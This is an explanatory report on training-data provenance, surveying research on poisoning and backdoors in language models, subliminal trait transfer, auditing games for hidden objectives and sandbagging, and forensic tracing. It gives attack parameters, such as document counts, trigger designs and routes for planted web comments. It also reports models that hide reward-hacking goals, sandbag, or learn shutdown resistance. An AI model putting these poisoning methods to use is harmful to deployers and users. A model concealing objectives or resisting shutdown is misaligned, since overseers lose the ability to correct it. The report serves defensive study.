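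With the same figures but more suppliers, careful companies can survive if they make at least two-thirds of the models, because the average value is then at least $130,000. But any of them could save $50,000 by dropping its records, and buyers wouldn't notice. This makes the problem worse than in Akerlof's example, where the owner of a bad car did not choose to make it bad.

A warranty can help buyers tell the careful company from the careless one. Suppose the warranty pays $1 million if a fault in the training data causes a loss, and the chance of this is 1% for the careful company's documented model and 7% for the careless company's undocumented one. The warranty costs the careful company $10,000 on average, so it can sell at $150,000 and still make $10,000. It costs the careless company $70,000 on average, which would wipe out its profit at that price. The careless company does better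 to sell at $90,000 without a warranty, so only the careful company offers one.

A warranty helps buyers tell a careful supplier from a careless one only if they can show that the supplier's data caused the fault, and poor records make that harder. If buyers can show this half the time, the warranty costs the careless company $35,000, and it makes $35,000 by offering one. Both companies then offer warranties, and buyers again cannot tell them apart. A payout of $2 million would restore the difference if the supplier could pay it, but a small company might go bankrupt instead.

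A certificate works only if the certifier can check the records against the actual data, loses something by approving false records, and ties the certificate to the exact model on sale. In this example, the certifier must also charge less than $20,000, which is the whole margin on a documented model.

The figures are invented, and they leave out reputation and repeat business, which can reward honest suppliers over time. Some developers do document their data well, so the collapse is not inevitable. Many public models are also free, so good records cannot earn their developers a higher price. The argument explains why good documentation may be scarce even when buyers want it, but it does not show how much of the actual scarcity arises this way.

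### Responsibility spread along a supply chain

When a system has more than one supplier, it is also unclear who should answer for a fault. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that an AI system is often the joint product of several organisations that are linked by flows of data and each control only part of the system. An organisation may know its immediate suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away. The paper calls this limit the organisation's accountability horizon.

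The insurer can see only a short way up its model's supply chain. It has a contract with the small company that fine-tuned the model, and that company accepted the base model developer's licence. Neither has any agreement with the people who published the repair invoices. Each organisation behaved reasonably given what it was told, but nobody has checked the whole chain. A warranty from the small company would cover only what that company knows or is willing to take a risk on.

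Small losses of information also add up. If each of four handovers independently preserved the records 90% of the time, the full history would reach the last organisation in 66% of cases.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh's paper is a legal and conceptual analysis, so it doesn't measure how often nobody is held accountable for a fault. Accountability is still possible when the work is spread among many organisations, because a law or contract can make one company responsible for the whole product, as product liability often does for manufacturers who buy in their parts. That company then has a reason to demand records from its suppliers, though it can only get records that somebody kept.

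## Experiments on how an unexamined component changes a model

In theory, an attacker who only contributes data has less power than one who trains the model. Experiments show how much the weaker attacker can still do. Researchers train two models that differ only in whether they include a bad component, then compare them. Because the researchers know exactly what went into each model, they can also consider whether a developer with equally good records would have avoided the harm.

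### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more documents to poison them, and the attack eventually becomes impractical. To test this assumption, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

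Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of all four sizes trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to see whether extra clean text would weaken the effect of the poisoned documents.

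The researchers measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not noticeably protect them.

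The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two follow-up experiments. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often that attack worked.

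### What a fixed number means for screening

A fixed number of poisoned documents is much harder to find when checking training data than a fixed share. If a share *p* of the documents is poisoned, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The last column of the table applies this to 250 poisoned documents, assuming that documents average 1,000 tokens.

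| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 144,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 480,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1.7 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 3.1 million |

If the attack had needed 0.1% of the documents, reading 3,000 would have been enough at every size.

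Automated filters have a similar problem. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 still gets 250 through, and 25,000 is only about one in ten thousand of the largest model's training documents. If the filter also wrongly rejects 1% of clean documents, it discards 2.6 million of them. Real filters can catch far less than 99%. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which three programs searched for unusual text in fine-tuning data that contained poisoned examples. In most configurations, the programs found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers.

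A developer would not notice 250 poisoned documents by watching the model's overall quality, which depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained clean and poisoned versions of the same models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it trained.

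The exponent *a* determines how much removing part of the poison helps. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε. At the clean optimum the loss is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so moving the weights a distance proportional to ε raises the loss in proportion to ε². Halving the poison would then remove 75% of the damage.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break the smoothness. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is rare examples, which carry a lot of information. Training that learns from them also absorbs more of the poison. In a simplified model they could solve exactly, one setting gives an exponent of 0.6 when data is limited relative to the number of parameters, and 1.33 when it is plentiful. Halving the poison removes about 34% of the damage in the first case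 and 60% in the second.

A complete list of sources would probably not have kept the 250 documents out of the 13-billion-parameter model, since a developer would also need some reason to distrust the sites the documents came from. A stored copy of the training data would be very useful once someone discovered the trigger, because the developer could search the text for every document containing it and see which other models had used the same pages.

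### From gibberish to harmful actions

The 250-document result applies to simple behaviours in fairly small models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that the rate varied with how they had inserted it. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

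Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training process. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

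One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in that company's ordinary work. Hu and colleagues ran the agent on each task 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
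|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the harmful command.

This attack took far more than 250 documents. By the team's count, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the training text, so 0.1% is about half a million. One 4-billion-parameter model trained with only 2,500 of these documents issued the harmful command on 1.4% of tasks containing the rare string, compared with 20% for a matching model trained with the full 0.1%. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend a lot on the behaviour. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment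 can't show whether the number of documents or their share of the text matters for this kind of attack.

### Whether planted text reaches the training data

In the experiments above, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider would have to get it past the web crawler and the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments on web pages make it through. The researchers inserted text into saved copies of pages, to avoid posting anything on real sites, and ran a public data-cleaning process on them.

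Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced the comments with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. At these rates, inserted text would get through on about 0.13% of all pages, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. An attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. The number of pages needed could be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways that don't show up in a saved page.

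Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest base model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

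Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that a backdoor stays inactive during clean training, so nothing corrects it, whereas a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so training has more chances to change it. The two teams also used different measures and mostly different model sizes. It is unwise to assume that fine-tuning removes a backdoor or preference from a large model, or that it never does.

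A record of who could write each passage on a page would help developers remove planted comments, because they could discard comments, or trust them less, before training. The page's address would not help with this, since the page itself may be reputable. Graf and colleagues recommend filters of this kind. Like Google, they note that publishing data sources can help attackers, and they add that publishing cleaning tools can too, although nobody has measured by how much.

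### When the address stays the same and the content changes

An older study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), found a case in which better records would have stopped the attack outright. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after its makers looked at them. The study pointed out that the images may have changed since then.

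When the owner of an internet domain stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner then controls what people receive from its old addresses. Researchers checked ten popular datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

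The list of addresses accurately recorded where each image came from, but not what it showed. Carlini and colleagues proposed adding a hash of every image so that people could reject any that had changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted their recommended checks. But a hash also changes when a website harmlessly resizes or re-encodes an image, so strict checking discards some good data.

Hashes cannot detect content that was already bad when the dataset's makers saved it. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes keeps the vandalised version. The team recommended taking snapshots in a random order, or waiting before adding recent edits so that moderators have time to reverse any vandalism. A page's edit history would help someone find the bad text later.

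### Medical errors that benchmarks missed

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing part of it with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the resulting models more likely to give harmful medical answers.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, so a hospital comparing models by their scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean one. Benchmarks can miss this kind of poisoning because they test a broad field with a limited number of questions, and an attacker can spread falsehoods about a few topics that those questions barely cover. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions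 of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored much like clean versions on three benchmarks.

A list of The Pile's sources would have been the same before and after the replacement. A hash would have revealed the change only if someone had tampered with the published file. Otherwise, a developer would have had to assess the medical text itself or use only sources that medical experts had reviewed.

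A defence that needs no records worked fairly well. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Medicine is unusually well suited to this method because so much of it is already in databases, whereas an insurer has no similar database of honest repair invoices to check against.

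### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

In most of these experiments, a careful reader who saw the right document might have noticed something wrong, but subliminal learning leaves nothing to notice. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named the phenomenon, and *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

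The researchers make a teacher by instructing or fine-tuning a model to have some trait, such as a preference for owls. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. A filter discards any answer that isn't a plain list of numbers, so owls never appear in the data. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

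According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or solutions to maths problems.

More worrying traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. A teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions produced number lists, and a student trained on them began to give harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, they kept only maths solutions that were correct and looked harmless, and the student still became misaligned. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits by reading examples and by asking other language models to classify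 them, but neither method worked reliably.

The transfer mostly depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. The lack of transfer to Qwen2.5 suggests that the lists of numbers didn't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could detect.

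### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher differs from the student only by a small change to its weights. If the student takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's output on any inputs, its weights move in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it.

A model with only two weights shows the idea. The teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1. The trait is a larger first weight, so the teacher's weights become 1.2 and 1. The training task, which is unrelated to the trait, is to compute the first weight plus three times the second. The teacher outputs 4.2 and the student outputs 4.0, a gap of 0.2.

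Training changes each weight in proportion to the gap and to how much the weight affects the answer. With a step size of 0.1, the student's first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, and its second by 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.06. The student has picked up a little of the trait from a task that included no questions about it.

Now suppose the student starts with weights of 1 and 1.2. Its answer is 4.6, which is too high, so training lowers both weights. The first falls to 0.96, which moves the student away from the trait. Most of the gap between the two answers now comes from an unrelated difference in starting weights, whereas all of it came from the teacher's trait when the student and teacher started with the same weights.

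The theorem covers a single small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't determine how strongly a trait will show up in behaviour, so it can't predict the 60%. But the team found the effect in a small image classifier too. A student model learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher model's outputs, though its training included no images of digits and none of the outputs that stand for digits.

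### What the hidden signal is

Researchers still disagree about how a preference for owls gets into a list of numbers. One explanation is that the model has learned a meaningful connection. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Another is that the connections are accidental, a sort of noise in the weights that the teacher and student models share.

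*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested these explanations by adding random noise to a model before making both teacher and student from it. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, whereas noise should have obscured the signal if it depended on meaningful connections. This is good evidence that accidental connections matter, though not that they are the whole explanation. Their role would also explain earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

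In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained student models on data from teacher models with various favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" more than its probability of saying "emerald". In 75% of their comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and the gains were larger among related answers. Similar traits also tended to change the teacher's numbers in similar ways, which is evidence against the idea that the link between trait and data is almost random.

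The finding means that someone who tests a student only for its teacher's known fault might miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong used only open models whose teachers and students had the same starting point, and they studied simple preferences, so it isn't clear how far the finding applies to something like a tendency to deceive.

Provenance is more useful here than in any of the other experiments, because the data's origin is the only visible sign of risk. A developer who knows which teacher model generated a dataset, and which base model the teacher was built on, can avoid training a closely related model on it. But this prevents harm only if someone already knows that the teacher has a bad trait. If the trait is discovered later, the provenance record lets the developer find every student model trained on the teacher's data.

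Choosing a student with a different base model may not always prevent hidden transfer. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a related form crossed between model families and survived content filters, even when the filters were given a full description of the attack.

### Weaknesses that adopters inherit

People who fine-tune a finished model need to know whether its faults will survive. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a way to test this. The researchers plant a backdoor, fine-tune the model on clean data for the same task, and then fine-tune it on programming and mathematics. The test is realistic because an attacker can't predict or control these later stages, just as whoever released a base model can't predict that an insurer will train it on accident descriptions.

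Fine-tuning does not reliably remove vulnerabilities already in a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, describes backdoors that an attacker planted using one dataset and that worked on more than ten tasks the attacker had not trained for. These backdoors remained highly active after further fine-tuning on other data. The survey also covers models whose backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes them. Even careful testing before fine-tuning would not reveal such a backdoor, so the user would have to repeat the tests afterward. Other attacks alter the pretrained weights so that the fine-tuned model leaks which examples its user trained it on.

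As with Log4Shell, a record of the model's lineage would mostly help after someone had discovered the backdoor, because adopters could check whether their model descends from the affected one. The record could prevent harm if it led an adopter to reject a model from an unknown publisher, but a model that performs well is tempting to keep.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) gives an example of that temptation. In its scenario, a security team that uses a language model to sort alerts replaces it with a fine-tuned version that scores better. The researchers built such a version by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 correctly labelled invented alerts and 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were labelled as harmless. Accuracy rose from 18% for the original model to 82.7%, but the new model dismissed every malicious alert from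 Alice in the test. A version trained only on the correctly labelled alerts reached 96% accuracy and dismissed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts.

The experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden, targeted fault than it appears. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that labeled every alert harmless would have been about 85% accurate on them and would also have missed all of Alice's attacks. The poisoned model may have been doing something close to that, in which case it would have missed attacks from other users too. A security team could have detected this by measuring the model's accuracy on malicious alerts separately.

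If the team in this story had seen the fine-tuning data, they could have counted the labels for each user and found that every alert from Alice, however suspicious, was marked harmless. But a publisher who had planted those alerts probably wouldn't list them on the model card, so the team would need evidence of what went into the model that didn't depend on the publisher's honesty.

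## Experiments on finding the source of a fault

When a model misbehaves, investigators have to work out what it is doing wrong and which component caused the fault. They can often find out what is wrong by testing the model, but to trace the cause they usually need the training data or something else that an earlier owner kept. Researchers measure how well people and tools do this by planting a fault and having someone investigate without being told what it is.

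### Auditing games

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and keep it secret, then challenged four research teams to uncover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from whatever grades the model's answers instead of doing what users want. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to show how much any tool or source of information helped, because one team may have been more skilful or luckier than another. The same people can't repeat the exercise, because they know the answer.

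Anthropic gave AI agents the same challenge because they can start over as often as necessary. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns inside a model. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

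Anthropic found that the data search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. This is fairly direct evidence that access to training data helps investigators, though it comes from one model with one fault. Even with the data, the agents failed more than half the time. They might do worse on a new challenge, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test them.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which the investigator had no access to the training data. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour they made four models, using two kinds of training data and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if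 any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the suspect model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the agent succeeded with this tool more than 80% of the time, perhaps because the models produced text like those documents. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

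Investigators without the training data can therefore sometimes learn what was in it from the model. Whether this works depends on how the developer trained the model, which an adopter may not know either. The agent also did not always use a good tool when it had one. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write the beginnings of the texts itself, it never tried the tool.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors who knew nothing about how a set of models had been trained could not reliably pick out the ones that hid their abilities.

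### Seeing the data without seeing the fault

People who have the training data may still not recognise what is wrong with it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, although Anthropic had used it to teach the model business skills. Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects like this, so the team built a system to produce more.

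The system searches for small datasets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause an unrelated behaviour in a model trained on them. It fine-tunes a small model on each candidate to see whether the behaviour appears. Other models then judge how natural the data looks and try to predict its effect. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Many of the datasets caused the same behaviour in models of other families and sizes.

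Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the data and predict a behaviour it would cause. On 64 datasets, some more surprising than others, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. Human review of training data therefore looks like a weak safeguard against this kind of fault, and AI review looks better.

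Someone tracing a known fault has an easier task than these readers, because they already know which behaviour to explain. If they have the data, they can also train on it and see what happens, rather than relying on reading it. Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model on 64 datasets, one of which causes the fault by itself. The developer can train a fresh copy on half of the datasets, check whether the fault appears, and continue with whichever half is responsible. Repeating this identifies the dataset in six rounds.

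This only works well if the developer still knows which dataset each example came from. If someone merged all 64 datasets into one unlabelled file, the developer can only split the examples at random, and each half will contain some of the bad ones. Poisoned examples usually work as a group, so both halves may have too few to cause the fault. If there were 250 poisoned documents, each half would get about 125. In the pretraining experiments with a gibberish backdoor, 250 were enough and 100 were not.

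### The arithmetic of search

Training on subsets is too expensive for most pretraining data, so investigators have to screen the documents instead. Suppose that a screen catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If there are *N* documents, of which *P* are planted, it flags

> 0.99 × *P* planted documents and 0.01 × (*N* − *P*) clean ones.

The table compares searching a whole collection with searching one source, assuming a record shows that all 250 planted documents came from that source.

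| | Whole collection | One source |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to screen | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Planted documents flagged | 248 | 248 |
| Clean documents flagged | 1 million | 98 |
| Planted share of everything flagged | 0.025% | 72% |
| Time to read them all, at one minute each | 8 working years | 6 hours |

Without the record, the screen would have to flag only one clean document in a million to get down to 98 false alarms. In this case, knowing the source reduces false alarms as much as making the screen's false-alarm rate 10,000 times lower.

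But the record has to be correct. If it points to the wrong source, the investigators will spend nearly two hours reading roughly 100 harmless documents. They also need a reason to suspect one source over another, such as a security advisory, because a list of a thousand sources doesn't narrow the search by itself.

### Working back from a wrong answer

Investigators can also start from the misbehaviour itself. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for classifiers, mostly of images, that begins with one input that an attacker got the model to misclassify. It assumes that the investigator has the model and all its training data, and that no more than half of the data is poisoned. The method then works as follows:

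1. For each training example, estimate how learning from it affects the model's final layer.
2. Sort the examples into two groups with different effects.
3. For each group, make a copy of the model and train it to forget that group while remembering the rest.
4. Give the attacker's input to the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the forgotten group was innocent, so discard it.
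5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when there is nothing more to discard.

The method searches for groups because a single poisoned example has little effect. In one test, the training data contained 50,000 small images, and 10% of them carried a yellow square that acted as the trigger. The method caught 98.9% of the poisoned images, and 99.5% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, these figures were at least 96.8% and 98.4%. The method took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

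The poisoned examples that the method missed may not matter much. In a test on photographs of faces, where a pair of glasses was the trigger, Shan and colleagues removed only the missed examples and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

Training-data attribution is a more general approach that estimates how much each example contributed to a given output. Shan and colleagues tested a well-known version, the influence function, which approximates how the output would change if one example were missing. On the small images with the yellow square, the share of poisoned images it found and the share of flagged images that were poisoned were both below 69%. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Newer attribution methods may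 do better than these 2022 results, but any method that scores training examples needs access to them.

Tracing a fault to particular examples doesn't reveal who supplied them. Shan and colleagues note that investigators need provenance records to learn this, so that they can drop an unreliable data vendor or secure a server that someone broke into. An investigator may therefore need both the data, to find the bad examples, and its provenance, to act on their source.

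### Why the same method failed on code

The high success rates of the 2022 method depended on conditions that real attacks may not meet. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method does worse when the training data is unbalanced. In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), Gao, Quan and colleagues tested the method on models that complete programmers' code, and it did far worse.

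Gao and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 planted ones. The planted files taught a model to suggest insecure code when a trigger appeared, such as code that skips checking a website's identity. The 2022 method missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the planted code resembling ordinary code too closely to form a separate group. The poisoned data was also much rarer, at 0.025% of the files instead of 10% of the images.

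The paper's method, CodeTracer, starts from one insecure suggestion that a user has reported. A language model describes what is unsafe about it and picks out the code responsible. CodeTracer then compares that code with each function in the training files and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, a language model checks whether each of these files does the same unsafe thing.

Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. It took under a minute and cost about 33 cents per reported suggestion. The attacks succeeded 17% to 89% of the time before the investigation, and at most 3% of the time after the researchers removed the files CodeTracer flagged. CodeTracer still worked with 8 million clean files to search.

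It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time, usually while looking for 20 planted ones. More than half of the files it flagged were therefore innocent in most tests. That seems much worse than the 2022 method's record on images, but the difference comes almost entirely from how rare the poison was:

| | Yellow squares in images | Planted code files |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 45,000 | 80,000 |
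| Poisoned examples | 5,000 | 20 |
| Clean examples flagged | about 25 | 25 to 72 |
| Share of clean examples flagged | about 0.06% | 0.03% to 0.09% |
| Innocent share of everything flagged | 0.5% | 56% to 78% |

Someone can check 90 files by hand in a day or so, so this result is very useful to a developer who wants to clean the data, but it is not good enough to justify accusing the people who wrote the files. An attacker could also submit a false report to make somebody else's files look responsible, which is why Gao and colleagues suggest that a person should review reports.

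CodeTracer doesn't need a record of where the files came from. It narrows the search by content, and because it always keeps 500 files, it can't wrongly flag more than 500, however large the collection is. This weakens the case for provenance somewhat, since a developer with the data and one example of the fault might find the bad files without knowing their source. But the method works because the insecure suggestion resembles the training code that caused it, so it would probably miss a fault that looks nothing like its cause, such as the dishonesty that came from business lessons.

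### Searching published training text and other stores

Outsiders can also search the training text of a few models whose developers have published it. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, finds passages in their training text that match parts of an answer word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Testing that requires an experiment like the removal experiment with the code files. Hohensinner and colleagues add that researchers can investigate where a model stores particular knowledge from its data only if the developer discloses both the weights and the sources.

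Documents in a retrieval store are easier to trace than training data, because the operator has them all and a document can affect an answer only if the system fetches it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to identify the poisoned texts behind a bad answer. The method missed fewer than 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of clean ones. When Gao and colleagues applied the same method to training files for code completion, it missed between 24% and 89% of the planted files across seven kinds of attack.

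In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending changes to its weights to a central server, while each keeps its own data private. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes a method for finding out which participant poisoned the model without seeing that data. It starts from one input that the finished model got wrong and uses some of the weight changes, which the server must have saved during training, before anyone knew of a problem.

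### When only the model is left

Most adopters have a finished model but none of its training data. They can scan the model for a backdoor, for instance by searching for a small change to the input that reliably switches its answer. Shan and colleagues adapted this kind of scan, along with three other defences, to trace attacks that had already happened. Some of the adapted defences worked on simple attacks, but all failed on stronger ones.

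*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that methods for reconstructing a trigger in a language model assume that the trigger is a particular word or sequence of words. Some poisoning has no such trigger and instead affects a whole task. For example, a model might mention one garage favourably in every summary of a repair dispute. To find faults like this, the paper's method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. It first looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model's predictions most. Then it collects both models' answers on those tasks and looks for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the base model's. The paper tests the method on 216 poisoned models from two families.

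This comparison only reveals what changed during fine-tuning, so it would miss a fault that the base model already had. The auditor also has to know which model is the base, and most pages on Hugging Face don't name one. Software that compares weights, such as the tool offered with *modelDNA*, may help identify the base model, but only if the auditor has a copy of that model to compare.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for revealing a model's hidden behaviours without the training data or the trigger. The auditor trains a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. These examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour closely, so an auditor can use the same set on many models. The method has worked in controlled settings, but researchers have yet to compare it with other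 auditing methods.

An adopter who suspects a particular dataset can also try membership inference. A positive result can justify suspicion but usually doesn't prove that the model learned from the data. None of these tests can rule out a backdoor hidden with cryptography.

### Looking for traits that leave no visible sign

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data, is especially hard to trace. Hadley and Gultepe tried to find the hidden signal by feeding teachers' lists of numbers to the original model and examining its internal activity. They already knew which animal each teacher preferred and which pattern of activity represented that animal.

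The model's internal activity as it read the numbers had no detectable connection with the animal. The researchers also examined gradients, which give the direction in which training on the numbers would push the model. The gradients pointed weakly towards the right animal when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, but showed no signal when they had used a written instruction. Hadley and Gultepe think they would probably not have identified any of the signals without knowing the answers in advance.

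Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, had more success by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. They reasoned that a teacher's hidden trait should affect everything it writes in much the same way, whereas the skills a student learns should vary by task. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset, records how the weights change, and looks for a change that is nearly the same in every copy.

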